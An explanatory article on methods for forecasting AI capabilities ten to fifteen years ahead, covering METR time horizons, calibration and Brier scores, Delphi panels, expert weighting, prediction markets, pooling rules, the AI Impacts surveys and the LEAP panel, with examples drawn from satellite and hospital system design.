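# Forecasting AI capabilities ten to fifteen years ahead: expert judgement, system dynamics and the design of long-lived systems

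## What is being forecast, and why is a horizon of ten to fifteen years hard?

Long-range AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do a decade or more from now. It is a branch of technology forecasting, which grew out of American military planning after the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as the prediction of the invention, timing, performance or spread of any useful machine, material, technique or process.

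Engineers who design long-lived systems depend on such estimates. Suppose a team fixes the design of a satellite in 2026 and expects to operate the satellite until about 2040. Nobody will replace its processor after launch, so the team has to decide during design how much computing power and electricity to reserve for AI software that does not exist yet. Aircraft designers face a similar choice about space, cooling and certification. A hospital group planning a network for the same period has to decide what an AI agent may read and change, and which AI-assisted attacks the network should withstand. The designers of an AI data centre have to plan a power connection that will outlast many generations of models. A team that makes no forecast still makes an assumption, usually that AI in 2040 will resemble AI at the time the design was approved.

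### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, best given with a date and a probability. For the satellite, it might be a 70 per cent chance that by 2036 an AI model running on 200 watts can plan a week of observations without ground staff. A scenario is a story about one possible future, with no claim that it is the likely one. Technology foresight is broader than both and involves studying several possible futures in an organised way to decide what to do now. In a foresight exercise for the satellite, planners might compare a future of small, capable models with one in which capable models run only in large data centres, and look for a processor that would work in either.

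Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, pioneered scenarios as a formal method early in the Cold War, while working on nuclear deterrence. According to the National Research Council, Kahn often began with a future free of surprises, knowing that such a future was improbable.

The council's committee judged a forecast more by the decisions that follow from it than by its accuracy, which nobody can know in advance. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review largely drafted by language models and checked by human researchers. They want planners to prepare for plausible and grave AI outcomes without first agreeing on the odds, as defence planners do for a crisis over Taiwan. That advice suits a government that can prepare for many things at once, but a satellite's designers have a single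 mass budget and need to know whether the future that justifies a bigger processor has a 5 per cent or a 50 per cent chance.

### Capability, deployment and social effect

People who argue about when some kind of AI will "arrive" often have different events in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events. The first is capability, when some system can do the task, probably while it is still inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products and workflows contain the capability. The third is social effect, when the capability measurably changes productivity, employment or national security.

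The gaps between these events can be long. Electrification raised productivity in American factories two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on jobs before 2045 can both be right.

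A designer may need all three dates for different parts of one system. The hospital network's defences should be based on the date of capability, because an attacker needs only one capable model. For an AI that reads scans inside the hospital, the relevant date is deployment, because the AI has to be an approved product with a supplier. The number of workstations the network must support depends on how many staff the hospital will employ, so the relevant date there is that of the social effect.

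Engineers use the technology readiness level (TRL), a scale devised by NASA, to measure how far a technology has progressed from a laboratory result to a working product. The scale runs from 1, where someone has observed the basic principle, to 9, where the finished system has worked in operation. A technology has a TRL only for a particular use, so a language model can be at level 9 as an office assistant and far lower as a flight controller.

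Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary with how the target is defined. Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Others define it as AI that matches the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, or that scores high enough on tests adapted from human psychology. The related term "transformative AI" often means a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while for the full automation of labour it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year difference in one place to the gap between capability and economic deployment, and in another to how the survey framed its questions. If the second explanation is right, an engineer who planned around either date would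 be relying on an answer that depends on the question's wording.

Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, suspect that vague targets are also a reason for the poor record of earlier AI forecasts, most of which aimed at machine intelligence in general. As a counter-example, they cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who plotted the ratings of the best chess programs from 1965 onwards, extended the line in their 1995 textbook, and correctly predicted that a program would pass the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. One success is weak evidence for a method, but the prediction was specific enough for anyone to check, unlike "machine intelligence by 2040". For the hospital, a comparably specific target would be a product, on sale by the end of 2036, that carries out a week's worth of network changes without help in at least 80 per cent of trials.

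### Measuring capability

The chess rating served as a figure of merit, a measurable quantity that stands for how good a technology is. In AI the usual figure of merit is a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Human experts score about 90 per cent on Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a widely used test covering 57 subjects. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023. The leading models' scores then clustered near the top, so a forecaster looking to 2040 needs a scale with more room for improvement.

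METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built one out of time. The METR time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages their successful times, using the geometric mean. It runs the AI agent six times on each task, then fits a falling curve to the agent's success rate as tasks get longer. In simple form the curve is

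P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^β),

where t is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H the probability is one half, so H is the 50 per cent METR time horizon.

H measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take humans, and an AI often finishes in a fraction of that time. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who knows the project. For these reasons, METR rejects the inference that an AI with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs.

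Equal multiples on the scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and thirty minutes of human time. Going from three minutes to thirty was therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are a factor of ten.

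The scale is least reliable for long tasks, which matter most for a distant forecast. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. By May 2026 it was marking every value above 16 hours as unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of METR measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Models did worse on work without a checkable answer. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

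There is disagreement about how much of a benchmark result carries over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time horizons, inferred from models' scores on a broader capability index, with figures published by OpenAI and Google on how AI performs their own staff's tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Converting between scales may account for some of the gap. Still, an engineer who needs a system to work unattended in a hospital should expect less of it than the benchmark figure suggests.

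### Stating and scoring a probability

A probability distribution shows how unsure the forecaster is, which a single date or number hides. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50 per cent METR time horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this forecast much too conservative, because a new model had already been measured at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

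Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Cotra is well calibrated, about 60% of the outcomes she forecasts in this way will fall between her lower and upper figures. One outcome cannot show whether she is, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss that range 40% of the time.

The Brier score puts a number on each yes-or-no forecast: the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. For a forecast of 80 per cent:

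- the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

A forecaster who assigns a probability of 80 per cent to each of ten events, eight of which happen, has an average Brier score of 0.16. Assigning 50 per cent to every event scores 0.25 and requires no knowledge.

### Why ten to fifteen years is an awkward distance

Forecasters can learn from scores like these only if they receive them. A weather forecaster learns the outcome the next day, but someone who makes a forecast in 2026 for 2040 waits fourteen years and might see three such results in a career. Skill on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones, and Sarma and colleagues point out that there are no resolved AGI forecasts to check. They also cite an analysis of past predictions, based on limited data, which found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless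 of when they made the prediction. A forecast of AGI in about 2040 falls close to that range, so a designer should ask what evidence supports the date.

Growth rates also have time to change. METR's record begins with models from 2019, so it is about half as long as the period from 2026 to 2040. The METR time horizon doubled about every seven months up to 2025, but Faisal reports that the latest doubling time is about 3.6 months. If the time horizon is one work week in late 2026, doubling every seven months for fourteen years gives 24 doublings and tasks of more than 300,000 working years. Doubling every 3.6 months gives almost 47 doublings and a result nearly seven million times larger. Tasks of either length would be of no use to anyone, so both extrapolations must stop being meaningful well before 2040, but the arithmetic cannot show when.

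More careful measurement is of limited help in forecasting this far ahead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. A systematic error in the human completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. That is about four months of progress at the latest rate, which hardly matters for a satellite, but a 10 per cent error in the doubling time compounds to a factor of roughly 20 to 35 by 2040.

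The way people build AI may also change. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, argues that current kinds of language models cannot reach human-level intelligence and that a different design is needed. Other researchers expect more computing power and modest improvements to be enough. Forecasters cannot tell which view is right by fitting a curve to data from today's models.

Still, 2040 is near enough for present spending to shape it. Sarma and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta together invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. Forecasts influence such spending and so help bring about what they predict. Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip, began as an observation and became a shared plan among chip makers. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

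### Three families of method

Methods for forecasting ten to fifteen years ahead rely on judgement, trend extrapolation or simulation. The forecasting consultant John Vanston recommends applying more than one of these to a question, and the National Research Council endorses his advice.

Judgmental forecasts get their numbers from people's stated beliefs. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán wrote *Toward New Horizons* for the US Army Air Forces. The report surveyed the technology of the war and proposed research for the years ahead, and the National Research Council calls it arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting. Because a forceful member can sway the rest of a committee, RAND, founded in the late 1940s to assist the Air Force, developed the Delphi method, in which experts reply anonymously over several rounds. In a 1964 study, RAND used the method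 to ask which scientific breakthroughs were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years.

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to the past values of a figure of merit and extends it. Moore did this for chips in 1965. By 1970 analysts were also using S-shaped curves, which rise slowly, then steeply, then level off, to model how new technologies replace old ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe extrapolation as the most widely used statistical technique in forecasting. Anyone can check the data and refit the curve. However, the trend continues only while its causes persist, and the method does not require the forecaster to identify them.

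In the late 1950s Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to simulate factories and their supply chains as quantities that accumulate, with delays and feedback loops between them. He called the approach industrial dynamics, later system dynamics, and by the early 1970s had applied it to cities and the world economy. In AI, the feedback loop of most interest is that better AI speeds up the research that improves AI. A modeller can simulate what happens to that loop if chips run short, which a fitted curve does not show. But someone has to write every equation, and the National Research Council warns that there is no theory of socioeconomic change from which to derive them. Its committee valued such models more for showing how results respond to changes in the assumptions than for any particular forecast.

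## How is expert judgement turned into a long-range forecast?

To produce a judgmental forecast, the organisers choose a group of people to ask, word the question and decide what form the answers should take. In surveys about AI, the wording alone has moved the result by decades. The organisers may let participants read one another's reasons and revise their answers. They then pool the answers into a single number or curve, and publish a figure such as an even chance of human-level AI by 2047.

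### Collecting the answers

Suppose the hospital group wants to know whether, by the end of 2038, it will be able to buy an AI product that runs its network without staff. AI researchers are an obvious group to ask, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) points out that they are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They may also know little about the non-technical influences on progress, such as medical regulation in the hospital's case.

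An organiser can add other kinds of expert, or superforecasters. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, includes both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) defines superforecasters as people who finished in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in one year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, or who had a very accurate record on the public website Good Judgment Open. Most of them earned the title on short-range geopolitical questions, so relying on them to forecast AI in 2038 assumes that their skill carries over.

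Different groups can give very different forecasts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared US adults with the staff of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It found that 39 per cent of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 91 per cent of the staff. The staff may have seen systems that the public has not, but they have also chosen to work for a company that depends on fast progress. The two percentages are not enough to tell which of these matters more.

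The next task is to word a resolvable question, meaning one where people who disagree now will be able to agree in 2038 on what happened. People would disagree about what counts as "runs the network without staff", so the hospital can instead reuse its earlier target of a week's worth of network changes, set a deadline of 31 December 2038 and name a laboratory to run the trials. It should then check that people understand the question as intended. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys that Grace leads describes one method, in which test respondents answer a draft while saying aloud what they think it means.

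Background information given with a question can also affect the answers. Murphy and colleagues asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and told them that the share was currently 2 per cent. The median answer was 18 per cent, nine times that baseline. A later version of the study behind the baseline gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 per cent, and the median answer is only a little over four times the midpoint of that range, 4.1 per cent. Nobody knows what the experts would have answered if they had seen the later estimate.

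Experts can estimate how likely an event is by a given date, or the date by which it reaches a given probability. Three such estimates are enough to draw a rough curve for each person. For example, an expert might give a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2070. For quantities, LEAP's organisers ask for a low, a middle and a high value. On the question about work hours, the median expert's low value was 9 per cent, which means a three in four chance that the true figure would be at least that high.

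### Rounds, weights and markets

In a Delphi exercise, experts answer separately and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary, typically the median, the range of the middle half of the answers and the main arguments. The experts then answer again, repeating the process until their answers stop changing much. For the hospital, one expert might answer 10 per cent because no regulator has a procedure for approving such a product. The others may not have thought of that, and can weigh it without knowing whether a professor or a junior engineer raised it.

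Anonymity removes the influence of rank, but participants can still see where the majority stands. An expert with good reasons for an unusual answer may still drift towards the median, which makes the final agreement look like better evidence than it is. Delphi panels also tend to be small. Gruetzemacher and colleagues invited 32 experts to a Delphi panel on priorities for AI forecasting research, of whom 15 took part and 12 completed the second round. That panel rated research questions for importance and feasibility and did not forecast dates. In a group of 12, the absence of two or three people with similar views can change the result.

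A one-shot survey avoids the problem of small numbers because organisers can write to thousands of people. Respondents answer once and never see the other replies, so nobody can sway the group, but they cannot learn from each other either. For example, a respondent who has overlooked medical regulation will not find out. Many will spend only a few minutes on a question that deserves days, and most of the people invited do not reply.

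Both methods usually treat experts as equals. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to weight them by performance. Each expert first answers a set of calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know and the experts do not. For each one, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5 per cent chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Cooke's method then computes two scores:

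- a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much through bad luck
- an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.

The expert's weight is the product of the two, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight. Suppose five of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90 per cent ranges. A calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts, so this expert would get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

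The method corrects for confident experts who are often wrong, provided the calibration questions resemble the real one. For the hospital, they might be about how many faults AI tools fixed in similar networks last year. An expert could answer these well and still have no special insight into 2038. With only ten questions, luck also considerably affects the weights.

A standing panel surveys the same people repeatedly, so its organisers can separate a real change of opinion from a change in who replied. As short-range questions resolve, the organisers can also learn who tends to be right. The resolved questions add to their stock of calibration questions, but it is still uncertain whether skill at short range carries over to longer ranges.

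In a prediction market, people bet money on what will happen. A contract might pay $1 if the hospital's product exists by the end of 2038 and nothing otherwise. A price of 40 cents then implies a probability of roughly 40 per cent. The price can move within minutes of news, and people who know more have a reason to bet more.

Markets work less well at long range because stakes earn no interest until the contract settles. At 4 per cent annual interest, $1 paid in 12 years is worth about 62 cents today. A trader who is 90 per cent sure that the product will arrive should pay no more than 56 cents for the contract, and should bet against the product only if the contract costs more than 94 cents. At any price in between, a savings account is the better investment, so the price can stay far from what traders believe. A market can reduce this problem by paying interest on stakes. With contracts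 on AGI, a trader who expects AGI to transform the economy also may not care much about winning a dollar afterwards.

### Pooling the answers

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 10, 30 and 80 per cent that the hospital's product will exist by the end of 2038. Their mean is (10 + 30 + 80) / 3 = 40 per cent, and their median is 30 per cent. A third rule uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

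- 10% gives odds of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111
- 30% gives odds of 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.429
- 80% gives odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, which here is (0.111 × 0.429 × 4)^(1/3) = 0.575. Converting back to a probability gives 0.575 / 1.575, or about 37 per cent.

The rules differ more when someone gives an extreme answer. If the third expert says 99 per cent instead of 80, the results change as follows:

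| Pooling rule | Answers of 10%, 30%, 80% | Answers of 10%, 30%, 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 40% | 46% |
| Median | 30% | 30% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 37% | 63% |

The mean is defensible when the experts reason from rival views of how AI develops and the organiser cannot tell which view is correct. If each of the three experts has a one-in-three chance of being right, the overall probability is the mean of their forecasts, 40 per cent. The mean's Brier score is also never worse than the average of the experts' individual scores. Here the mean scores 0.36 if the product arrives, compared with an average of 0.45 for the experts, and 0.16 compared with 0.25 if it does not.

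In a large survey, where some people misread the question or type a number carelessly, the median is safer than the mean because one wild answer hardly affects it. But it ignores how far the other answers lie from the middle. Murphy and colleagues report medians for most questions, but they use means when experts divide their probability among several scenarios, because the medians for those scenarios may not add up to 100 per cent.

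The geometric mean of odds suits a small group of practised forecasters who choose deliberately between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. It also gives the same forecast whether new evidence is applied before or after pooling. Suppose a trial result is twice as likely if the product is on course for 2038 as if it is not. Each expert should then double their odds, which doubles the pooled odds and raises the forecast from 37 to about 54 per cent. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives 51 per cent if the experts update first, but 57 per cent if the organiser pools first and then updates. However, a single answer of 0 per cent makes the geometric mean zero whatever the others answer, so the rule is a poor choice for a mass survey.

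Weights can matter more than the choice among these rules. If Cooke's method gave the three experts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weighted mean would be 23 per cent.

A single figure also hides how far the experts disagree, since three answers of 40 per cent have the same mean as 10, 30 and 80. In LEAP's first three rounds, differences between experts accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's stated uncertainty accounted for the rest. The hospital's planners should therefore ask for each expert's answer and reasons. They may learn that the expert who answered 10 per cent expects regulators to refuse approval, and can then investigate that themselves.

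### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the organisers contacted 1,634 authors for the 2016 survey and 21 per cent replied. In 2023 they contacted about 20,000 people, and 15 per cent took part.

Two of the questions concern AI that can do everything people do. One defines "high-level machine intelligence" as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other defines "full automation of labor" as the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Grace and colleagues report these years for an even chance of each:

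| Survey | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts' summary of it is titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

The 2047 date depends on the pooling method as well as on the answers. Each respondent gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, to each person's points. They then averaged the cumulative probabilities from all the curves for each year, and the average reached 50 per cent in 2047. This method applies the mean rule from the hospital example year by year, so 2047 need not be the date a typical respondent had in mind. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey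 forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that both the fitting and the averaging depend on the analyst's judgement.

Because 85 per cent of the people invited in 2023 did not reply, the results might also reflect who chose to take part. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying respondents, sending reminders and describing the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. It also compared those who replied with those who did not, and found that people with a first degree from Asia were 84 per cent as likely as average to take part. They expected high-level machine intelligence sooner than others did, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The comparison covered characteristics that the organisers could look up, such as gender and education, and would miss a difference in opinion between otherwise similar people who did and did not reply.

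The respondents also estimated when AI would reach 39 narrower milestones, including folding laundry and building a payment website from scratch. A milestone counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. In the pooled 2023 forecast, all but six of the milestones had at least a 50% chance of being feasible within ten years.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecasts for individual tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 repeated tasks moved later, while the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Respondents evidently did not derive the general date from the dates for specific tasks. An engineer who needs a particular capability should therefore use the forecast for that capability where one exists, since a shift in the general date may be a poor guide to when it will arrive.

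The surveys also covered the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Respondents read an argument that, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely as not to be broadly correct. The median respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance that global technological progress would accelerate dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80 per cent chance that it would do so within thirty.

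### How wording changes the date

AI Impacts varies the form of its questions. In 2023, it gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked for the years, for example the number of years until a 50 per cent chance. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the probabilities. The first group's answers put a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The two forms would have produced the same curve if respondents held settled beliefs.

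Counting from 2023, those answers correspond to 2040 and 2057. For a satellite due to retire in 2040, the first figure implies an even chance that such AI will arrive within its working life, and the second implies a much smaller chance. Grace and colleagues combine the two groups to arrive at 2047. Averaging is reasonable when neither form is clearly better, but it does not show which group was closer to the truth. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one sample.

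The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations" is larger still. The survey's wording rules out economic deployment as the reason, although Sarma and colleagues offer it as one. Both definitions include the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption" and exclude jobs or tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too.

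The two questions also differed in other ways. Before answering about all occupations, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would become automatable, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last. Thinking about that occupation may have led them to give a later date. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap.

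They also estimated the date less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 years. This offers some support for the earlier date, since it is much closer to the 24 years for all tasks than to the 93 years for all occupations, though it concerns single areas of AI and assumes a steady pace. Even the later forecast matters to someone designing for 2040, because it gives a 10 per cent chance by 2037.

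### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP has far fewer participants than the AI Impacts surveys but asks more of them. Its original 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote explanations averaging 92 words.

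Murphy and colleagues found few differences between the forecasts of the four professional groups. That result may not hold for staff at the leading AI companies, since only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of the five largest developers. Individual experts disagreed widely. A quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expected less than 10 per cent.

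LEAP's eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The experts' median year for this, assuming it happens, was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. The superforecasters also answered 80 per cent, with a median year of 2047.

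The dates apply only if AGI arrives, so planners need to multiply the probabilities attached to them by the 80 per cent chance that it does. This gives about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 (0.8 × 0.25) and about 40 per cent by 2050. An even chance overall requires a conditional probability of 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8), which a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 estimates reaches in about 2057. This result is approximate because it combines medians from separate answers, but on the panel's own estimates, a planner who took 2050 as the date of an even chance would be several years too early.

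The institute's article defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote gives a different definition, in which the system must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, with no limit on cost. The forecast year could depend on which definition the panellists had in mind.

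The panel also forecast a measurable milestone, an 80 per cent METR time horizon of eight hours on software tasks. The median expert gave an even chance of reaching it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. This question is much easier to resolve than the one about AGI, but the answer reveals less about work outside software.

Panellists also forecast the effect of AI on society by 2040, about fourteen years ahead, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale ranks credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35 per cent chance of level 8, 24 per cent of level 9 and 11 per cent of level 10.

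The institute had asked the same question in mid-2025, so it could compare the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Because the same people answered twice, the rise came from people changing their minds rather than from a change in who responded.

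### A vote share reported as a probability

LEAP's first report, published in November 2025, misdescribed one of its most prominent results. Murphy and colleagues had outlined scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems would do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. The report gave the average expert's probability for this scenario as 23 per cent.

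*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the actual question was "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, so respondents were predicting a share of votes. An expert who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance might expect 90 per cent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10 per cent if it does not. Her expected share would be 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. A colleague who considers rapid progress impossible, but thinks a quarter of the panel will choose it regardless, would give nearly the same answer, 25 per cent, despite holding a different belief about AI.

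The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23 per cent of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The data are still flawed, because at least one participant read the question as a request for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same.

The institute asked about the panel because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the votes and score the forecasts. The AGI question in the eighth wave takes a similar approach but explicitly asks for a probability. Its answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about what other experts will call AGI. The institute could have asked the panel for these beliefs separately, and a designer would want the one about AI.

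### Crowd forecasts

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post probabilities and be scored for accuracy. It combines the forecasts, giving more weight to recent ones. Participants stake no money, so they don't lose interest on it while waiting for an outcome, as traders can. But they choose to take part and may share an enthusiasm for the subject. 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* put the Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system at 2031.

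In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues wrote that prediction markets' central estimates for AGI fell in the 2030s, and that Metaculus forecasts for both a weaker and a stronger definition of AGI had moved from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025. The crowd therefore expects AGI ten to twenty years earlier than LEAP's experts do. The difference may come partly from who takes part and partly from the targets, because LEAP's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation and sets a limit on cost, while Metaculus uses a list of capability tests.

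Some expert dates have stayed stable while crowd forecasts have shifted a lot. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence fell between 2040 and 2050. LEAP's conditional median is 2050, at the end of that range, even though AI changed enormously in the decade or more between the two. The definitions and samples differ, so the match does not establish that expert opinion stayed the same. Stability also doesn't make the experts right. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that both experts and superforecasters have recently underestimated progress on short-range questions about AI.

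## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

Very few people have checked forecasts made ten or more years earlier. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, searched for such checks for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and concluded that we can learn little from them. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, one group expected reliable weather forecasts to be in use between 1972 and 1988, but did not say how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, so someone who was right half the time may have been well calibrated or badly overconfident. Most had little reason to try hard, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. Without a simple baseline for comparison, a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

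Some checks of past forecasts measure whether a technology had arrived by a deadline, while others measure whether it arrived close to the predicted date. Forecasters look much more accurate on the first measure.

### Arrival by the deadline

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, tested forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Their five sources included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 statements from these sources, including forecasts that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout and that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets.

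Kott and Perconti read each statement as a claim that the technology would reach TRL 8 by 2020, meaning that a complete system had passed its tests and demonstrations but had not yet proved itself in real missions. A product on sale or in experimental use in any technologically developed country also counted. They did not ask whether armies had adopted the technology, because adoption depends on wars and politics as well as on engineering. Ten senior US Army scientists, working independently, scored the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four assessors for each statement. Where assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing judgement, with special regard for those who knew the field best.

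The average score was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 statements were at least half true. Forecasts about collecting and processing information averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about sensing scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

The way Kott and Perconti selected and scored the forecasts probably made them look more accurate than they were. They left out publications with no clear date and statements too vague to assess. Any arrival before 2020 counted as a success, even if it came within a year or two of the forecast. The most serious omission, as they acknowledge, is that they did not count technologies that appeared by 2020 but that nobody in the sample had predicted. A satellite's designers can suffer as much from an unforeseen development as from a predicted one that never arrives. However,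 the assessors scored the forecasts about two years before the deadline, so they may have missed a few late arrivals.

The average also describes a pool of forecasts, not any one forecaster's record. For example, one source expected no ground or air platform to carry a laser weapon, while two others expected aircraft with lasers powerful enough to destroy other aircraft.

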